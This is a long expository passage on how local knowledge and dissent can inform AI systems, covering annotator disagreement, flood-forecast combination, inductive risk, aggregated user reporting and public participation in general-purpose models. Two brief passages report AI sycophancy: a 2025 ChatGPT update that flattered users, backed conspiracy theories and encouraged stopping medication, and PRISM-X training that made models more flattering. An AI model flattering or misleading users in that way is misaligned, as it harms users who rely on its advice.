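Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify. Simplification is legitimate when developers limit the system's purpose, explain their choices, keep a record of dissent and alternatives, and give the people affected a right to revise or appeal.

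Accessibility rules for buildings are a good example of legitimate simplification. In the United States, a new wheelchair ramp may generally rise no more than one inch for every twelve inches of its length. The rule doesn't account for the weather or the user's strength, though both affect whether she can get up the ramp. But anyone with a tape measure can check a ramp, and disabled people can complain about a steep one or campaign for a stricter rule. They are probably better off with this crude number than with a subtler standard that nobody can enforce.

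Under the fourth condition, a model could predict residents' inclusivity ratings perfectly and still flatten inclusivity if residents couldn't challenge how the ratings defined it. Two cities could use the same model with the same six criteria, and only the one without an appeals process would be flattening inclusivity. Someone who holds the common-standard view can accept the first three conditions, because they amount to a requirement to report uncertainty honestly. The fourth concerns who has the authority to decide, and it belongs to the justice case for participation. An appeals process alone wouldn't show that the six criteria were well chosen.

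Mushkani chose the three projects for their relevance, so they can't show how common flattening is. Mushkani's suggested remedies, including an audit framework and ways of training on neutral answers, are untested.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

The simplest alternative to using the majority's label is to train a model to predict what share of people would give each answer. For the 20 posts in the first example, the target would be "20% see harm" instead of "harmless". This records how much people disagreed but not who they were. A post that one annotator flagged by mistake would get the same 20%.

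Another approach is to predict each annotator's answer separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran built a model in which a shared part processes the text and a small separate part for each annotator predicts that person's label. On seven tasks, it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. It also better indicated which texts people would disagree about.

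In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein addressed cases like the 20 posts. Their model first predicts which group a post is about and then how members of that group would rate it. It was 22% better than their baseline at predicting individual annotators' ratings and 33% better at predicting how much the ratings varied.

Someone still has to decide what to do with these predictions, because a platform can't partly remove a post. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which the people running a system specify a jury, for instance one in which half the members are women, and the model predicts how it would vote. When practitioners in their study chose juries for judging online comments, those choices changed 14% of the decisions. A developer who uses a majority vote is also, in effect, choosing a jury, but may not notice.

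Predicting how a group would answer can turn into stereotyping. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict people's labels on five tasks from characteristics such as age and gender. The predictions improved, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular annotators. They learned very little about how the characteristics related to the labels. Fleisig and colleagues had found demographic information useful, but less necessary when annotators were asked about their experiences online. A company that wants to know how disabled people would judge a post should therefore ask some of them rather than rely on a model prompted to answer as a disabled person.

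Researchers using these methods can still decide in advance how to score a model, even when there is no single right answer. The 2025 round of Learning with Disagreements, a research competition, included tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm. It scored systems on how well they predicted the spread of people's answers and, separately, on how well they predicted each person's answer.

### Telling disagreement from error

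People also make mistakes when they label data. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets were wrong. A developer who preserves an error, such as a dog labelled as a cat, as if it were a minority perspective makes the dataset worse.

The company can test for noise by showing annotators the same posts again a few weeks later. If the fifth annotator flags different posts the second time, her labels are mostly noise. The company can also check who made the lone objections to the 20 posts. If they were random slips, equally likely to come from any of the five annotators, the chance that all 20 would come from the same person is less than one in ten trillion. So she isn't slipping at random, but she might have a view that nobody else in her group shares. To find out, the company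 should ask several more members of her group, separately. If they flag the same posts and outsiders don't, alpha will be high within each group and much lower when the company pools their labels.

Annotators can also explain their labels. Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this in *VariErr NLI* (2024), using 500 pairs of sentences. Annotators said whether the first sentence made the second one true, made it false or left it open. They gave 1,933 reasons for their labels, and in a second round judged whether their own reasons and each other's made sense. If an annotator later rejects her own reason, her label was almost certainly a mistake. If people who chose a different label accept her reason, both labels may be legitimate.

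Even a consistent, well-explained view that a whole group shares can be wrong. The older adults in Stockholm who overestimate their risk of crime may well agree with one another, but police records or a survey of victims can show that they are mistaken. The same evidence can't show that they are wrong about feeling afraid, just as an X-ray can't show that patients are wrong about how much their knees hurt.

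The word "harmful" in the company's instructions could mean two things. If it means that the author intended an insult, the fifth annotator could be mistaken, and the author's other posts would be good evidence. If it means that the post hurts the people it is about, she and other members of her group are the best witnesses, and the four who saw nothing wrong have little to add. The company has to choose a meaning before it can count any label as an error.

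## How to weigh local knowledge against technical validation

The height of a flood is a matter of fact, unlike the meaning of "harmful", which the company that labels posts can choose. Suppose a town issues flood warnings using a model that did well on storms its builders had held back for testing. One autumn afternoon the model predicts that a stream will rise to 6 feet at the bottom of Mill Lane, where water enters the houses at 8 feet. Residents expect 12 feet, because at this time of year leaves block the culvert that carries the stream under the road. The town has until evening to decide whether to evacuate them.

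There is no agreed method for settling such a dispute. The town could average the two forecasts, or give each side the questions it is best placed to answer. It could act on the residents' warning before anyone has proved it. It could let each side check its own claims and then compare the results, or have everyone debate the matter under shared rules.

### Averaging the forecasts

Suppose the water peaks at 10 feet. The model was 4 feet too low and the residents were 2 feet too high, but the average of their forecasts is 9, which is only 1 foot out. An identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994 explains why:

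squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. Each forecast is 3 feet from the average forecast, so their variance is 9. Subtracting 9 from 10 gives the average forecast's squared error, which is 1.

Because a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, but it can easily be larger than that of the best one. If the residents had said 11 feet, the average would have been 8.5 feet, which is off by 1.5 feet, while the residents' forecast would have been off by only 1 foot. The average of two forecasts beats both only if they fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller one, which the town can't know beforehand.

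The identity also applies only to a plain average scored by squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that, even under squared error, it doesn't hold if someone combines the forecasts in another way, such as by taking the higher one.

Scott Page, a social scientist, has used this identity to argue that diverse groups predict well. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that greater diversity doesn't guarantee a smaller error, because the individual forecasts may also get worse. If the residents had said 20 feet, the variance would have risen from 9 to 49, but the average squared error would have risen from 10 to 58, and the combined forecast would have been off by 3 feet instead of 1.

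Disagreement is useful when it comes from people who are accurate but make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of AI models, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. Grok 4 had only the third-best score on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two were largely interchangeable. These figures come without margins of error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

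By the same reasoning, residents could improve the town's warnings even if they were less accurate than the model, as long as they misjudged different storms than it did. They would add very little if they got their forecasts from the town's app.

### Weighting by past accuracy

A town that has recorded the errors of past forecasts can do better than a plain average. The standard method, which the economists John Bates and Clive Granger proposed in 1969, weights each forecast in inverse proportion to the variance of its past errors. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 feet and the residents' errors 1 foot, the variances are 4 and 1. The weights are then in the ratio of 1/4 to 1, or 0.2 for the model and 0.8 for the residents. The combined forecast is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.8 feet, with a standard error of about 0.9 feet.

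As in the underpass example, these weights assume that neither forecast is biased and that their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight for the model is

(1 − 2ρ) ÷ (5 − 4ρ).

With no correlation, this gives the model a weight of 0.2, but at a correlation of 0.5 the weight is zero. A town that still gave the model 0.2 would then do slightly worse than one that used only the residents' estimates. If the residents are also biased and overestimate every flood by 2 feet, perhaps because they remember the worst ones best, that combined forecast will be 1.6 feet too high on average. The town can subtract a steady bias, but only after enough floods to measure it.

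Even when the assumptions hold, the town has to estimate the weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that simple averages often beat sophisticated weights that should do better in theory, partly because weights based on a short record are unreliable. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) calculates the variance this adds to the combined forecast by multiplying the variance of the estimated weight by the variance of the difference between the forecasts, which is 5 in the flood example. If the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, the added variance is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. This raises the variance of the combined forecast from 0.8 to 1, the same as the residents' forecast alone. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined forecast would be no better than a plain average. Mill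 Lane may flood only once every few years, so the town will need a long time to collect enough data for reliable weights.

The size of the disagreement also matters. If both forecasts were unbiased and their errors were independent and normally distributed, a gap of 6 feet or more would occur less than 1% of the time. More likely, one of those assumptions is wrong, for instance because the model treats the culvert as clear. The town should have someone inspect the culvert before it averages the two forecasts.

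Scoring and combining forecasts works best when people make them often and in the same units, and when the results arrive quickly, as with the daily rain forecasts in Ghana. It doesn't work for a resident's complaint that the warnings come too late for her to move her mother, because she isn't predicting a number.

### Giving each side its own questions

Her complaint suggests dividing up the questions. Measurement would establish how high the water is likely to rise, and the people who live with the floods would decide what counts as a flood, how much notice they need and how many false alarms they will accept. Collins and Evans divide decisions in a similar way, into a technical phase and a political phase. Dividing the questions this way works well for knee pain, where patients can judge the pain while doctors interpret the X-ray.

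A strict division between local knowledge and technical validation risks excluding what local people know about the technical question. It would have meant asking the Iñupiat whalers only what bowheads mean to them and leaving the counting to scientists, who were missing most of the whales. On Mill Lane, it would mean asking residents how they feel about flooding and ignoring what they know about the culvert.

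Technical questions can also contain judgements about harm, like the 20% limit in the Swedish screening trial. Suppose the model's builders trained it to minimise squared error, as many do. That treats forecasts 4 feet too low and 4 feet too high as equally bad. For the residents, the low forecast means water in the bedroom, while the high one means a wasted night in a school hall. If they think forecasting too low is nine times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount, the best forecast is the level that the water has only a 10% chance of exceeding. With the combined estimate of 10.8 feet and its standard error of 0.9, that level is about 12 feet, more than a foot above the squared-error forecast from the same evidence.

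The builders could avoid this problem by publishing the chance of every water level and letting residents pick the one at which they want a warning. Other choices are harder to hand over to residents. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error when they choose a method, decide which data to accept and interpret the results. Her examples come from animal studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer, in which researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance. A strict level produces fewer false alarms about dioxin but misses more real cancers, and only a better or larger experiment can reduce both errors at once. Researchers usually use the level that is customary in their field or built into their software, so they may not notice that they have made a choice about other people's health.

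### Acting on a report before anyone has proved it

The town may have to act this evening, before it knows who is right. Suppose its engineers think the model has a serious fault on 5% of streets. Suppose also that, in a typical season, residents report a problem on 60% of the streets where the model has a fault and on 10% of the streets where it works properly. Some of those mistaken reports might come from someone confusing an overflowing drain with the stream. Of 1,000 streets, the model has a fault on 50, and residents report a problem on 30 of these. They also report one on 95 of the other 950. The model therefore has a fault on 30 of the 125 streets with a report, so a single report raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 24%.

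The town could respond by pausing the model on that street, which means ignoring its forecasts there and acting as if the residents were right. If this prevents all the harm that a fault would cause, pausing is worthwhile when 24% of that harm is greater than the burden of pausing. The harm must then be more than about four times the burden, compared with more than 20 times before the report. Moving a few households to a school hall for the night is a small burden compared with a flood that catches them asleep, so on these figures the town should move them.

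How much a report should count depends on who sends it and why. A second report from someone who noticed the problem independently would raise the chance of a fault to about 65%, but a neighbour repeating the first report would add almost nothing. If people are so annoyed with the town that they complain on 30% of the streets where the model works, one report raises the chance only to about 10%. A season without any report is also weak evidence. With the original figures, it lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 2%, and by less if the people affected have given up complaining.

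Richard Rudner made the philosophical argument for this approach in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends "on how serious a mistake would be". People should demand much better evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term inductive risk for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

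Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin replied that scientists can leave such judgements to others. An engineer could tell the mayor that the chance of a fault is 24% and let the mayor decide what to do. Rudner's answer to this kind of objection was that reporting a probability of 24% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 24%. This isn't very convincing, because the engineer could also give a range and explain what it depends on. Douglas has a better answer. Researchers have already taken risks in choosing their methods and data before the mayor hears a number, and the mayor never finds out about those risks.

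Inductive risk affects how much evidence the town should ask for, but not how strong the evidence is. The residents' fear of a flood is a good reason to act on a 24% chance, but it doesn't raise that chance. Douglas accepts this limit, and it matters for local knowledge because people with a lot to lose can be just as wrong as anyone else.

It is also not always safer to believe the person who raises the alarm. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a paper on the history of cold fusion, quotes Douglas's 2007 comparison of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Flood warnings call for the emergency room's approach. A neighbour's report that the family next door is neglecting its children also draws on local knowledge, but acting on it at once could take children away from good parents.

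This approach also differs from some versions of the precautionary principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* explains, that principle shifts the burden of proof, so that a product's maker has to show it is safe instead of others having to show it is harmful. The calculation for Mill Lane doesn't put the whole burden on either side, and a report might not be enough to justify pausing the model if doing so were expensive.

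The calculation needs a starting estimate of the chance of a fault, which somebody has to guess. If people can agree only that it is between 1% and 20%, one report raises it to between about 6% and 60%. The town should then pause if the harm from a fault would be more than about 18 times the cost of pausing, and needn't if it would be less than about 1.7 times. In between, the answer depends on how cautious the town wants to be. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) deals with decisions like this, in which the data leave several answers open and planners have to consider values as well as knowledge.

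Calling a model validated is a decision, and a mistake in either direction can affect public policy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which low scores suggested that such outcomes are hard to predict. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may miss a chance to make their policies more effective. If governments wrongly conclude that these outcomes are easy to predict, they may spend public money on systems that fail the people they are meant to help.

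Acting early leads to many false alarms. In the example, 95 of every 125 pauses are unnecessary. Residents who have spent three nights in a school hall because of false alarms may stay at home after the next warning. Early action therefore suits steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, and the town should use each pause to check whether the report was right.

### Letting each side check its own claims

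If there is time before the next storm, each side could check its claims in its own way, as in the Multiple Evidence Base approach. The engineers would compare the model's output with their gauge readings, while the residents would compare memories and photographs, ask the oldest people on the street and look for stains on cellar walls. They would bring the results together only after these checks.

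This is a good way to begin, and it may show that both sides are right, as with the lake's trout. If the only gauge is upstream of the culvert, the model could predict the water at the gauge very well and still be wrong about Mill Lane.

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino gives a reason to expect some results like this. She thinks it is an open question whether every natural process has a single correct account. A biologist who studies what genes contribute to an organism's growth holds the environment constant, and so learns nothing about what the environment contributes. Someone who studies the environment does the reverse. Both accounts may be correct even if no one can merge them.

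But a stream can't peak at both 6 and 12 feet in the same place. Suppose each side's checks pass 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The chance that both forecasts pass is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, whether the residents or the model is right, so the town can't use the two passes to decide which to believe. With residents' checks that passed only 5% of false claims, both forecasts would be four times as likely to pass if the residents were right as if the model were. But to know that the residents' checks were this strict, someone would have to compare them with outside evidence, which this procedure is meant to avoid.

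### Arguing under shared rules

Longino is better known for an account of how people with different assumptions can criticise each other productively. She argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only with background assumptions that connect the two. When the engineers take the model's good test results as evidence that it will work on Mill Lane, they assume that water there behaves as it did in the test. Like Harding, Longino worries about assumptions that everyone in a group shares. She adds that the survival of these assumptions may even make people more confident in them, and that outsiders are more likely to notice them.

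Longino has four norms for making criticism effective. In the town, they might work like this:

- There are recognised places for criticism. The town holds a public meeting before the wet season and publishes the objections.
- People respond to criticism. The engineers either change the model or explain why they haven't, and residents do the same with their own claims.
- Everyone can refer to public standards. The meeting agrees on what counts as a flood and which measurements would settle the matter, though anyone can challenge these standards too.
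- Intellectual authority is equal, but tempered. Nobody's objection counts for less because she rents her house or has no degree, although people can still recognise that some know more about a question than others.

Under these norms, no one has to drop an assumption just because someone shows that it is unproven. The engineers could keep assuming the culvert is clear until someone finds evidence against it, but they would have to admit that this is an assumption and be less confident in the forecast. The warning system can then report a wider range of water levels for streets where its assumptions are in doubt.

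The philosopher Anna Leuschner objected in 2012 that Longino's norms are circular. A group needs good standards to decide whose perspectives are relevant, but by Longino's account only a group with all the relevant perspectives can produce good standards. In practice, existing members could use their standards to keep others out. Leuschner proposes deciding who takes part by political means, such as quotas.

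Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, argues that inviting people to take part isn't enough, because experts can still ignore them. Eigi instead understands shared norms as a duty to answer one another. Residents don't need to accept the engineers' methods before they join, as long as each side has to respond to the other's questions. Eigi's example is the 2005 Arctic Climate Impact Assessment. Indigenous people helped write and review parts of it, chose how far to be involved in each chapter, and contributed their knowledge of snow, ice and changes in the weather.

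This reply solves how to let new people in, but it gives the group no way to decide who is right once they join. The Arctic example is evidence that people cooperated well, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were more accurate. Discussion also takes time. It suits decisions about how to build and test a warning system, but it is too slow for a decision needed tonight, when the stream will rise before the meeting ends.

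### When the record itself is in dispute

So far, the town has had a reliable record of past floods. Suppose instead that its record comes from insurance claims, and that most people on Mill Lane rent their homes and have no insurance. The record shows two floods there in 20 years, while residents remember ten. The model predicted only the two recorded floods, so it matches the record perfectly but misses eight of the ten floods residents remember.

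Held-out testing can't show whether the record or the residents are right, because the held-out storms come from the same record. A weighted average would have the same problem. Its error variances would also be calculated from the record, and the residents would get very little weight because eight of the floods they reported are mistakes according to the record. Like the official whale estimate of 1977, the test is circular, since its result depends on the record already being right.

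Resolving the dispute requires evidence that doesn't depend on either side's account. The fire service may have a log of the cellars it has pumped out, and photographs on people's phones have dates. The town could also put a sensor just below the culvert and ask both sides to write down their predictions before each storm. The sensor could be faulty, but whether it works isn't what the two sides disagree about, and anyone can check the water level with a measuring pole.

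If every record is incomplete, the town can estimate how many flooded homes they all missed. Suppose that after one storm, insurance claims list 20 flooded homes, a door-to-door survey finds 30, and 12 homes are on both lists. The survey found 12 of the 20 homes with claims, or 60%. If it found the same share of all flooded homes, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. This works only if the reports are true and being on one list doesn't affect a home's chance of being on the other. If some tenants neither make claims nor answer the door, the estimate of 50 is too low.

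The sensor may take years to record enough floods, so the town will need different procedures at different times. Tonight the town can only compare the likely harm with the cost of acting. During the winter, each side can check its evidence, and people can meet to decide where the sensor goes and what result would change their minds. Weights based on past accuracy should come last, once there are enough scores to make them meaningful.

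### Turning personal reports into evidence

Recent work on AI evaluation offers ways to use people's experiences even when nobody has a good record of what happened. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company, which had not caught the problem in its own tests before the release, withdrew the update about a week later.

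*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this worked partly because it was easy to make funny or shocking posts about the problem. So many people shared examples that the social network in effect added up the reports. A fault that harms a small group in a less striking way won't get the same attention. The paper therefore proposes permanent systems in which anyone affected by an AI system can report a bad experience, someone looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns trigger action.

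Organisations often don't look for patterns in the reports they collect. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together. By contrast, the FairFare project combined figures on the pay of rideshare drivers, who already suspected that they were being underpaid. The figures helped the drivers to organise and influenced legislation.

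Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) want people with lived experience to judge a system's output as it appears, an approach they call "lived-experience-in-the-loop" in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*. They worked with a mental health organisation in New Jersey whose staff have been through similar difficulties to the people they support. Sixteen staff and ten service users discussed comic strips about an AI system that would recommend resources. They worried that its generic advice would fit badly with local circumstances, and that staff who relied on it would lose their skills and authority. These are good hypotheses from people who know the work, but the study didn't test them.

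A large number of reports doesn't prove that a system is at fault, because some people complain more readily than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test that allows for this. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people the system affects. Suppose Mill Lane has 4% of the town's homes but sends in 14% of the complaints about missed warnings, which is 3.5 times its share. If its residents make at most twice as many complaints per missed warning as the town as a whole, the system must be failing them at least 1.75 times as often as average (3.5 ÷ 2).

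Complaint counts can also understate a problem. If tenants complain half as often as other residents about each missed warning, a system that misses warnings for them twice as often will draw the same number of complaints per person from both groups.

Reports arrive one at a time, and someone who checks for a pattern after every report will eventually find one by chance. One version of the test accounts for this by using imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. If the group's share of reports is below the chosen limit, the stake shouldn't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. To limit the chance of wrongly flagging any of 29 groups to 10%, the test flags a group only when its stake reaches 290.

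Dai and colleagues tried the test on old reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. They set the limit at twice a group's share of vaccinated people. Depending on the version, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, by late February or late March 2021. Studies of vaccine reports confirmed only later that young men were most at risk. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Doctors' early case reports might have pointed to it at the time, but a search across every possible symptom would have been slower and raised more false alarms.

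The test also needs a limit on how much more readily one group complains than another, and the complaints alone can't supply it. If the town's engineers believe that Mill Lane residents make four times as many complaints per missed warning as everyone else, then 3.5 ÷ 4 is less than 1 and the complaints no longer show that anything is wrong. The residents will say they complain because their houses flood. To find out, the town would have to check a random sample of homes for flooding after a storm, including homes whose residents never complained.

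## Whether local knowledge can shape general-purpose models

Most of the systems that local knowledge has improved do a single job, often in a single place, and people can reach whoever built them. The residents of Mill Lane, for example, can find the people who run their flood model and show them the culvert. By contrast, a few companies train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for everybody, before anyone knows most of the jobs the models will do. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counts 257 AI models on sale, of which two came from India. A nurse in Kerala who relies on one of the others cannot show its developers how her clinic works.

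A company first trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. By the time outsiders can try the model, the company has already decided whether to build it, which text to use and how much of that text is in each language. Changing the text means training the model again, at great expense. Outsiders can still affect four later steps. The company trains the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and may also train it on written principles. Anyone with access can test the finished model. If the company allows it, a hospital or a tribe can also adapt the model by training it on its own examples or supplying documents for the model to use when answering.

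In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to involve the public in general-purpose models. They found that most stop at asking for people's opinions or including them in a discussion, and they think there is a "participatory ceiling" on what such attempts can achieve. One cause is that companies answer to shareholders and have little reason to share control. The other, which would remain even if a charity owned the model, is that local people know about particular situations but the company needs rules that work everywhere, so it asks them abstract questions. A high-school teacher, for example, can say a great deal about using an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has no special knowledge of whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" in a chatbot for the whole world.

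Suresh and colleagues care mainly about shifting power, so the ceiling they describe is chiefly a problem for the justice case. It might matter less for the epistemic case, because people can teach a model something useful without having any say in its release, as the patients in the knee study did.

### A layer for each field

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation away from the general model, which they call the foundation. They would add a "subfloor" for each field, such as clinical care or journalism, between the foundation and the finished application, which they call the surface. Each subfloor would hold shared data, adapted models, audits and rules. A non-profit, a union or a local government would run it instead of the company behind the general model.

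Their medical example is software that writes the doctor's notes from what is said in appointments. It has to work for every patient's accent, because its mistakes can end up in the medical record. Patient organisations would each collect speech from their own communities and name the risks that worry them most. An organisation in a mainly Black area, for instance, might ask midwives what could go wrong in maternity care. The subfloor would use the pooled recordings to train and audit one speech recogniser, and each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use it.

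Pooling reports from many clinics would make faults easier to find. Suppose a clinic sees 20 patients a year who speak a certain dialect, once each, and the software makes a serious mistake in 5% of their appointments. The clinic has a 36% chance of having no such mistakes all year. A hundred clinics like it would have about 100 such mistakes a year between them.

People could also use a subfloor to bargain with the company. In the journalism example, a union collects its members' articles and demands payment for their use, which no single writer has the leverage to do.

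Suresh and colleagues' three case studies are all hypothetical (the third is about banks that wrongly decline card payments), so they can't show whether a subfloor would produce better systems. Te Hiku Media's platform for smaller Indigenous communities provides something similar to a subfloor for language tools. Suresh and colleagues also raise several difficulties. An adapted model inherits the general model's faults, and it is unclear who is responsible when one of those faults harms a patient. A subfloor for the whole English language could concentrate power much as a company does. The people with most at stake may also have little time to do the work.

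### Principles from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to give the public a say in a general-purpose model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant ones.

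A simple majority vote would have let a large group impose its views on a small one. The team therefore grouped people by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement that 90% of each group accepts scores 0.81. A statement accepted by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one also has 90% support overall, but it scores only 0.70. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the first statement would be included.

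*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still calls this a kind of majority rule. The description is fair because the method protects only groups large and distinctive enough to show up in the voting. People who use wheelchairs or speak Navajo would probably be scattered across both groups, where other members could outvote them.

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the Anthropic model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred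 the Anthropic model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

Oddly, the public model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two or three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to take sides. That fits the participants' wish for impartiality, which is different from wanting a chatbot to share their views.

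The team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. Still, the experiment shows that members of the public can write a usable constitution with little loss of model performance. It shows much less about local knowledge, because the principles describe good behaviour in general and contain hardly any facts about particular places. The organisers also removed requests that a constitution can't satisfy, including one that the AI should keep up with current events, which is close to what a resident of Mill Lane would need.

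### Ratings from 75 countries

Companies usually collect ratings of model replies from contractors and publish little about who those contractors are. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied how much it matters who does the rating. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The researchers linked every score to a profile of the person who gave it.

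The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' scores counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

The team also simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for the whole country. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited people who weren't white worse. Even the best model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when it appeared with three others, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but short of a majority.

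Two years later, 530 of the participants came back for an experiment that used their ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small open model from Meta, one on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also adjusted to each person. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which, as well as to the original model and one whose instructions described them. They preferred the two trained versions, but adjusting to each person helped very little beyond the pooled ratings.

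This is encouraging for efforts to put diverse feedback into one model for everybody, but it doesn't show that the diversity helped. Unlike the knee study, *PRISM-X* had no comparison model trained on as much data from a narrower group, such as Californians, so the gain may come from more training on this kind of conversation. The training also made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to build a relationship with the user. People favoured this in a short test, but it may not be good for them in the long term.

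The team had GPT-4o simulate the participants from their own profiles, a method that could save a company money. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the right order, but they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. They also raised different topics from the real participants and were much more alike. A model simulating a Kenyan farmer can't report anything about her farm that it hasn't already learned.

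Real participants don't share much local knowledge either when they only rate replies. A person who gives a high rating to an answer about malaria hasn't told the company anything about malaria in her district. All of the participants also took part in English.

### Tests that local people write

Outsiders have the most freedom at the testing stage, and a test can cover facts as well as preferences. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages. The company worked with 261 Indian experts, including a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a scholar of Kannada. The experts wrote the questions, ideal answers and marking criteria, and an AI model marks the responses.

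At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 had the top score, 34.9%, and the older GPT-4 Turbo got 12.1%, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a starting point and a poor guide to what AI can do now. They also didn't measure how much the models knew about India, because OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed. If the experts had written 10,000 questions and the models could answer 7,700 of them, a test made of the other 2,300 would still have produced very low scores.

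The more recent *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tests models on 3,471 factual questions about India. In August 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62.0%, GPT-5.4 Mini 37.8% and Google's Gemma 4 31B 37.3%. Sarvam 30B, from an Indian company, got 27.7%, although it is about the same size as the Gemma model. These are all small or cheap models, so the best ones available would probably do better. An AI model wrote the questions from existing text, and each answer had to be one to five words taken directly from that text, so the test covers only knowledge that somebody had already written down.

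*Inspect India Evals* (2026) found the opposite a month earlier. Sarvam-M, another model from the same Indian company, scored 60% on cultural knowledge, while four foreign models scored between 10% and 30%. All the scores are multiples of 10%, so the test probably had only about ten questions. If so, Sarvam-M got six right and the runner-up got three, a difference that could easily be luck.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a test of health advice that researchers in India and the United States built from the questions ordinary users ask. They first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, most of which already ran chatbots. They then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions that they would put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. A person with dengue asked whether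 eating papaya leaves would help. Another person described family advice that a medical exam would be unlikely to mention, and asked what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

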